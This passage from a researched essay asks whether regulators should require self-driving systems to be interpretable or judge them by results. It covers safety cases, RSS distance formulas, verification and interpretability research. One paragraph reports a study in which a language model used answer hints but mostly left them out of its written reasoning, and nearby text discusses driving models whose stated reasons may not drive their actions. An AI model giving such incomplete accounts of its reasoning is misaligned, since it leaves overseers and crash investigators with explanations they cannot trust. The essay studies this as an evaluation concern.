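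Under British law, drivers banned by a court for a serious offence may have to take an extended road test to regain their licence, which lasts about 70 minutes instead of 40. An ADS that returns after a suspension should likewise face a longer test than a new one, with the most runs in the situations that led to the suspension and some in situations that the repair might have affected.

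## Whether a machine driver must be understood as well as tested

A driving examiner watches a learner drive for 40 minutes without asking how the learner's brain recognises a pedestrian, and relies on abilities that nearly all people share. An authority cannot assume that a self-driving car has these abilities, but engineers can inspect the car's internal workings, which an examiner cannot do with a learner's brain. Whether the authority should require such an inspection depends on what it hopes to find out.

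### Four kinds of understanding

Suppose the car in the van test hits the dummy. Someone who understood the mechanism could trace the camera image through the network's calculations to show why the car braked late. Someone who understood the design could say why the company chose those cameras and that training data, and why it expected them to be good enough. Someone who could explain this one decision could name what made the difference, such as the dummy's grey coat. Someone who could predict failures would have known before the test that the car brakes late for grey coats at dusk.

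| | Human driver | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Mostly unknown | Engineers can compute every step, but few steps have a known meaning |
| Reasons for the design | None, because nobody designed the driver | Known to the developer, if it kept records |
| Explanation of one decision | Easy to get, often unreliable | Partial and hard to check |
| Prediction of failures | Good for groups of drivers | Poor for situations nobody has tested |

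Authorities' knowledge of human drivers mainly lets them predict failures. They can't say when a particular sober driver will fail to notice a cyclist, but they know from crash records how much alcohol, tiredness and inexperience raise the risk. Engineers, by contrast, can have a complete record of a neural network's calculations and still be surprised when the car fails to detect a white lorry.

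*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) separates machine transparency from assurance transparency, which is roughly the ability to trace and audit what the developers did. If a vehicle fails to yield, investigators may need to know why its developers included or changed certain training data. The two kinds of transparency overlap here, because the data is part of the machine's history and the developers chose it. But an authority can demand the developers' reasons even when nobody understands how the network makes its decisions.

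### The case for judging by results

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer then at Google, told *Wired* in 2018 that it would be a "complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations of how AI systems work. People can't explain how they do most things, he said, and someone who has to explain a hiring decision will make up a story. He would regulate AI systems by how they perform. He gave self-driving cars as one example, saying that if they have far fewer accidents than human drivers, they are a good thing even if nobody quite knows how they do it. On another occasion he said that developers cannot tell regulators exactly how neural networks work, according to Reuters' *Google’s Hinton says AI poses new challenges to regulators*.

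Medicine offers a precedent. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. He argues that when causes are not fully known, explaining a result can matter less than producing it and checking it. Doctors can even do harm by relying on a convincing explanation. In the 1980s, they gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. When researchers tested two of these drugs in a trial, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo.

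Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Human decisions rest partly on hunches, and people often invent reasons afterwards. Society accepts these reasons if they justify the action by what the person believed and wanted. Zerilli and his co-authors think a machine should give the same sort of explanation, such as that the car braked because it took a figure for a pedestrian about to cross. They support a right to explanations but object to demanding to know a machine's inner workings, especially if authorities then choose a simpler system that makes worse decisions.

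Psychologists have good evidence that people's explanations of their own actions are unreliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the researchers suggested it. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

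People ask for less transparency from one another than from algorithms. Experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, described by Young (2022) for the British Psychological Society, suggest that this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

So the comparison with human drivers doesn't justify requiring a machine to explain accurately how it works. But an authority can judge a machine by its results only if it has those results. A drug trial tests the same tablet that patients will later take, whereas a driving system may get new software every few weeks and move to a city with different weather. The trial also counts deaths before the drug goes on general sale, which is infeasible for a car. Hinton's rule works best for a fleet that has already driven hundreds of millions of miles on similar roads. For a new company with no such record, an authority has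 to predict the results from other evidence.

Requiring a more readable system could lead to more injury crashes. Waymo's cars have had about 67 per 100 million miles. If a readable system had 20% more, it would add about 13 over that distance, and an authority would have to show that readability prevented at least as much harm in some other way. Nobody has measured whether readable driving systems are less safe.

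### The case for asking more of a machine

In a reply to Zerilli and his co-authors, the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard that asks more of machines than of people. One of their arguments uses the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's automatic stability system pushed the nose down after a single faulty sensor sent it an incorrect angle reading. Explained in terms of beliefs and goals, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and acted sensibly, but the useful explanation is that the designers let one sensor control it. People can inspect and change a machine's design far more easily than a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold that designers bear more responsibility for it and should meet a higher standard, unless the burden is too great.

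That argument is a good reason to demand design records but a weaker one to demand readable neural networks, because Boeing's system was conventional software that engineers could read line by line. An approval process that had properly examined the system's reliance on one sensor could have found the fault without research into neural networks.

They also argue that some networks have no beliefs that anyone could report. A network may combine thousands of pixel values into a quantity that matches no human concept, and "it took the figure for a pedestrian" would then be a guess about the network. A second program can produce a plausible approximation of the network, but nobody can check whether it is faithful without understanding the original. This problem matters less if the authority wants a justification for the car's action. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is….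 justification* that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, which is different from revealing how it reached the decision. Braking for a child in the road is correct whatever the network computed, but this gives no assurance that the car will brake for the next child.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people may be just as opaque as machines but argues that human opacity is familiar. The hidden processes in human brains evolved slowly, are much the same from person to person, and have long been observed, whereas AI systems change quickly and learn from different data with different goals. On this view there is no double standard, because a new kind of human with equally unfamiliar processes would deserve the same suspicion.

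Hill's argument fits driving well, because the end-to-end systems that Li and colleagues tested sometimes passed a hard case and failed an easier one, which an examiner would not expect of a person. Hill concludes that AI should be more transparent, but his premises support only the broader conclusion that it needs more evidence. A long driving record could show that an opaque system is stable and safe, at least until the software or the roads change.

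Human explanations are also useful because they can guide what people do later, even if they were false when given. In follow-up studies, people who had defended choosing a face they never chose tended to pick that face later. Similarly, a learner who tells an instructor "I slow down for parked vans" has made a commitment and will probably try to keep it. A separate program that writes explanations for a driving network does not influence the network's driving in this way.

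Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects explanations of opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argues that an approximate explanation must be wrong in some cases, since a perfect one could replace the model. She prefers to build understandable models from the start, and disputes that they must be less accurate. Her best-known example uses three short rules to predict rearrest from age, sex and earlier offences, and is about as accurate as a proprietary system used by American courts.

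Rudin's argument applies better to a self-driving car's planner, which can work from a list of objects, than to the perception network that produces the list. A camera image consists of millions of numbers that mean little separately, unlike the handful of meaningful entries in a court record. Rudin's group has built image networks that justify a label by pointing to similar parts of known pictures, but recognising a bird in a photograph is a much simpler task than driving through a city.

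Sifakis (2026) says in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that safety-critical systems need failure rates of around one in 100 million hours, and that AI components currently cannot achieve this. He also thinks good behaviour is not enough evidence of trustworthiness, because a trustworthy agent must act intentionally, understand the norms it follows and answer for what it does.

At 25 mph, Sifakis's target failure rate would be about 27 times lower than the American road death rate. Demonstrating it only by driving would take 300 million hours, or 7.5 billion miles, without a failure. Sifakis is right that testing can't prove a car meets the target before release, but no existing way of inspecting a network can prove it either. As for intention, a cyclist is safe if the car gives way, whether or not it understands why, and the company can be held responsible for the car in court.

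### What understanding would add to more testing

Knowledge of how a system works is most valuable for situations that nobody has staged. Suppose a car has a rule never to pass a parked van so fast that it couldn't stop within 10 metres. With a response time of half a second and braking of 7 m/s², the highest permitted speed v satisfies

0.5v + v²/(2 × 7) = 10

which gives about 32 km/h. Anyone who can read the rule knows that it limits the car's speed past every van it detects. By contrast, 300 clean runs past one van at one speed only show that the failure rate is below 1% in that scenario. The rule's weakness is the condition that the car detects the van, which brings back the perception network and the need for tests.

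An inspection might also reveal that a network gets the right answer for the wrong reason. If a network had learned to brake for the platform under the dummy, every further run with the same platform would seem to confirm that it brakes for children. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) gives a similar example. A network that learns from videos showing the car's dashboard may learn to brake when the brake light comes on, because the light and the braking always appear together. Ordinary black-box tests can expose both faults, but someone must first suspect them and then remove the platform or hide the dashboard.

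After a crash, investigators can use the readable parts of a system, as they did with Uber's records of detected objects in Tempe. An end-to-end network may leave no such records, but investigators can still feed the recorded sensor data back into the same software version and change one thing at a time, such as turning the pedestrian's grey coat red. If the network then brakes a second earlier, they have found a cause without examining its weights. This works only if the car stored enough data and the company kept the exact software. It also doesn't explain why the coat's colour mattered, so retraining on grey coats might leave the same problem with grey umbrellas.

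Understanding how a self-driving system works could save the most test driving when the system is updated. UN Regulation No. 156 requires a controlled process for installing a retrained version, according to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs. Zhao and colleagues calculated that an assessor who was 99% sure the new version was no worse than the old one would need about 150 million fewer clean miles than an assessor who was 80% sure. Knowing what the update changed could give an assessor that confidence, but it can also mislead. Waymo's engineers knew they had changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions, but did not foresee that it would drive around school buses.

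### What engineers can inspect now

Sifakis sees a gradual shift towards modular designs, whose parts exchange data that engineers can read, but developers such as Wayve and Tesla have moved towards end-to-end driving. UniAD, a research system from 2023, is one compromise. It trains perception, prediction and planning together but still outputs detected objects and predicted paths. These outputs help engineers find errors, but the fact that the system detected a pedestrian doesn't prove that the planner used that detection.

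Another approach leaves the network opaque and puts a readable checker after it. The best-known set of rules for such a checker is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. It turns five principles into formulas: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. For a car at speed v behind another at speed u, the minimum safe distance is

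d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

where ρ is the response time, a is how hard the rear car might accelerate before it responds, b is how hard it will then brake at the least, and c is the hardest the front car might brake. With speeds of 30 and 20 m/s, a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 6 and 7 m/s², the distance is about 67 metres. If the network proposes a path that would bring the car closer than this, the checker can reject it.

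Mobileye's engineers prove that if every road user followed the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), there would be no collisions. If only the automated car follows them, it will never cause a crash, as RSS defines cause. No number of tests could give such a guarantee, but it holds only if its assumptions do. If the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, the safe distance rises from 67 metres to 107, so a checker still set for dry roads will approve dangerous gaps. A checker that gets its object list from the car's own perception network will also approve a path into a white lorry that the network missed.

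A second, independent perception system would reduce that danger. If each system misses a vehicle once in 10,000 hours and their errors are unrelated, both will miss in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But if just 1% of one system's misses occur in conditions that also make the other miss, they will fail together about once in a million hours. Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot rule out such rare shared failures in software in general.

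Formal verification tries to prove that a network has a given property. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented a method called Reluplex and applied it to networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 units that could each be on or off. That makes 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many to try one by one, so Reluplex handles many at once and rules out those that can't occur. The researchers proved, for example, how the network would respond whenever another aircraft was far away and much slower. The proof covers every combination of inputs in the stated range, including those that fall between test points.

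Newer tools handle much larger networks but usually prove narrower properties, such as that slightly brightening or darkening the pixels of one photograph won't change the network's output. If the photograph shows a child, the proof doesn't cover the same child turned sideways. A stronger proof would have to cover every image that contains a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to define that set mathematically, whereas "far away and slow" in the aircraft networks was a range of numbers.

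Interpretability researchers look for meaning in a network's internal calculations. In 2017, Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA highlighted the parts of the camera image that most affected PilotNet, a network that steers a car. These included lane markings, the edges of the road and other cars. They then found that shifting only the highlighted parts sideways changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, and much more than shifting only the background. This check is important because highlighted images can mislead. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that some highlighting methods still produced similar pictures.

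Such research can show that a network uses lane markings. It is much harder to show that nothing else in the image, such as a shadow, could ever override them, and an authority would need that assurance before accepting an inspection in place of a test.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some recent models output a written explanation along with a planned path. NVIDIA described one such model, Alpamayo-R1, in October 2025. It might output an explanation that the car is slowing because a pedestrian is about to cross, and then the path. NVIDIA reported that the model could run in a car with a delay of 99 milliseconds, and released an open version, Alpamayo 1, in January 2026.

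NVIDIA also tested whether the text matched the action. Its software converts the planned path into simple manoeuvres, such as slowing or turning left, and compares them with the written text. Rewarding the model for agreement during training raised this measure of consistency by 37%. The training partly answers the complaint that a machine's explanations don't influence its decisions, since it makes the driving and the text agree more often. But agreement doesn't show that the text caused the action, because a car could write "slowing for the pedestrian" but slow down because it had learned to slow near parked vans.

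To test whether a model's written reasoning affects its driving, researchers have to change or remove the reasoning. Xurui Song and colleagues did this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), using driving models trained to write their reasons before planning. Removing the reasoning made little difference to the planned paths, while removing information about the car's own motion and its route made a large difference. The result may not hold for Alpamayo, whose training explicitly rewards consistency, so someone would have to repeat the experiment on it.

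The written reasoning of general language models can also leave out what influenced their answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave reasoning models test questions with hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

An assessor could run a simple version of these experiments on any driving model that writes before it acts. In simulation, the assessor would replace "a pedestrian is about to cross" with "the road is clear" and leave the images unchanged. If the car still stops, the text doesn't control its braking, and investigators shouldn't treat it as an explanation after a crash. If the car drives on, the text is part of the decision, and one wrong sentence could cause a fatal crash. The result is useful to an authority but doesn't make the car safe, and the written reasons are still most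 useful for searching driving logs for possible misunderstandings.

### Justifying the process instead of the network

Current standards mostly require the manufacturer to justify how it built and tested the system, which avoids the choice between interpreting the network and trusting its results. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard that Koopman helped to write, first appeared in 2020 and centres on a safety case. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, which the developer must address or show to be irrelevant, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular road test. Its clauses on machine learning require arguments about the training method, data quality, robustness to input variations, and changes after release.

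ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles in more detail. The developer has to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data from collection onwards, analyse how it could fail, and assemble the evidence into an assurance argument. For the van test, this might mean stating how early the network must detect a half-hidden child, showing that the training data include enough such children in poor light, and explaining what the rest of the car does when detection is late. Explainability is one of several properties, including robustness, that can support the argument, so a developer can meet the specification even if nobody can explain how the network reaches its outputs.

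The UN's Regulation No. 185 reflects a similar position in its safety case and audits, and Japan has asked whether end-to-end networks need anything more. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output, but it leaves type-approved vehicles to vehicle law. Future rules on AI under that law must take these requirements into account.

This approach also has a philosophical defence. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a proposal that the public should be able to see what goals a system serves, which trade-offs its designers made, and how well it achieves those goals where it operates. For a driving system, the trade-offs would include how much delay the company accepts to avoid passing a cyclist too closely. People can debate that choice without knowing the network's weights. They can also hold the company to that choice,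 which is harder to do with an explanation that a program produced after a crash.

The main criticism of safety cases is that they can be well written but wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was about a year old. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found the document full of errors and concluded that a careful one would have identified the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

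Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that this is a weakness of the method as well as of the people. Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. An independent assessor helps, but the developer usually pays the assessor and always knows the system better. Long documents make the problem worse, because a reviewer with a few weeks may check that every claim has evidence attached without checking whether the evidence is sound.

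A safety case is harder to make for a neural network than for conventional brakes, because known physics connects a brake's design to its stopping distance, while no such theory shows that good data and careful training will make a car brake for unfamiliar children. A safety case can describe the training process in detail and still rely on test results for that step. Waymo says it makes a safety case before each release. If it made one for its August 2025 release, that safety case did not prevent the school bus fault.

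UL 4600 partly remedies this by attaching measurements to the claims and continuing to check them after release. A developer that claims its cars stop for school buses would set in advance the number of failures to stop at which the claim fails, then count them. By that standard, Waymo's claim would have failed long before the school district's police in Austin issued their 20th citation. The authority could have seen this without understanding the network, though Waymo's engineers needed to understand at least part of the system to find out why the cars hadn't stopped.
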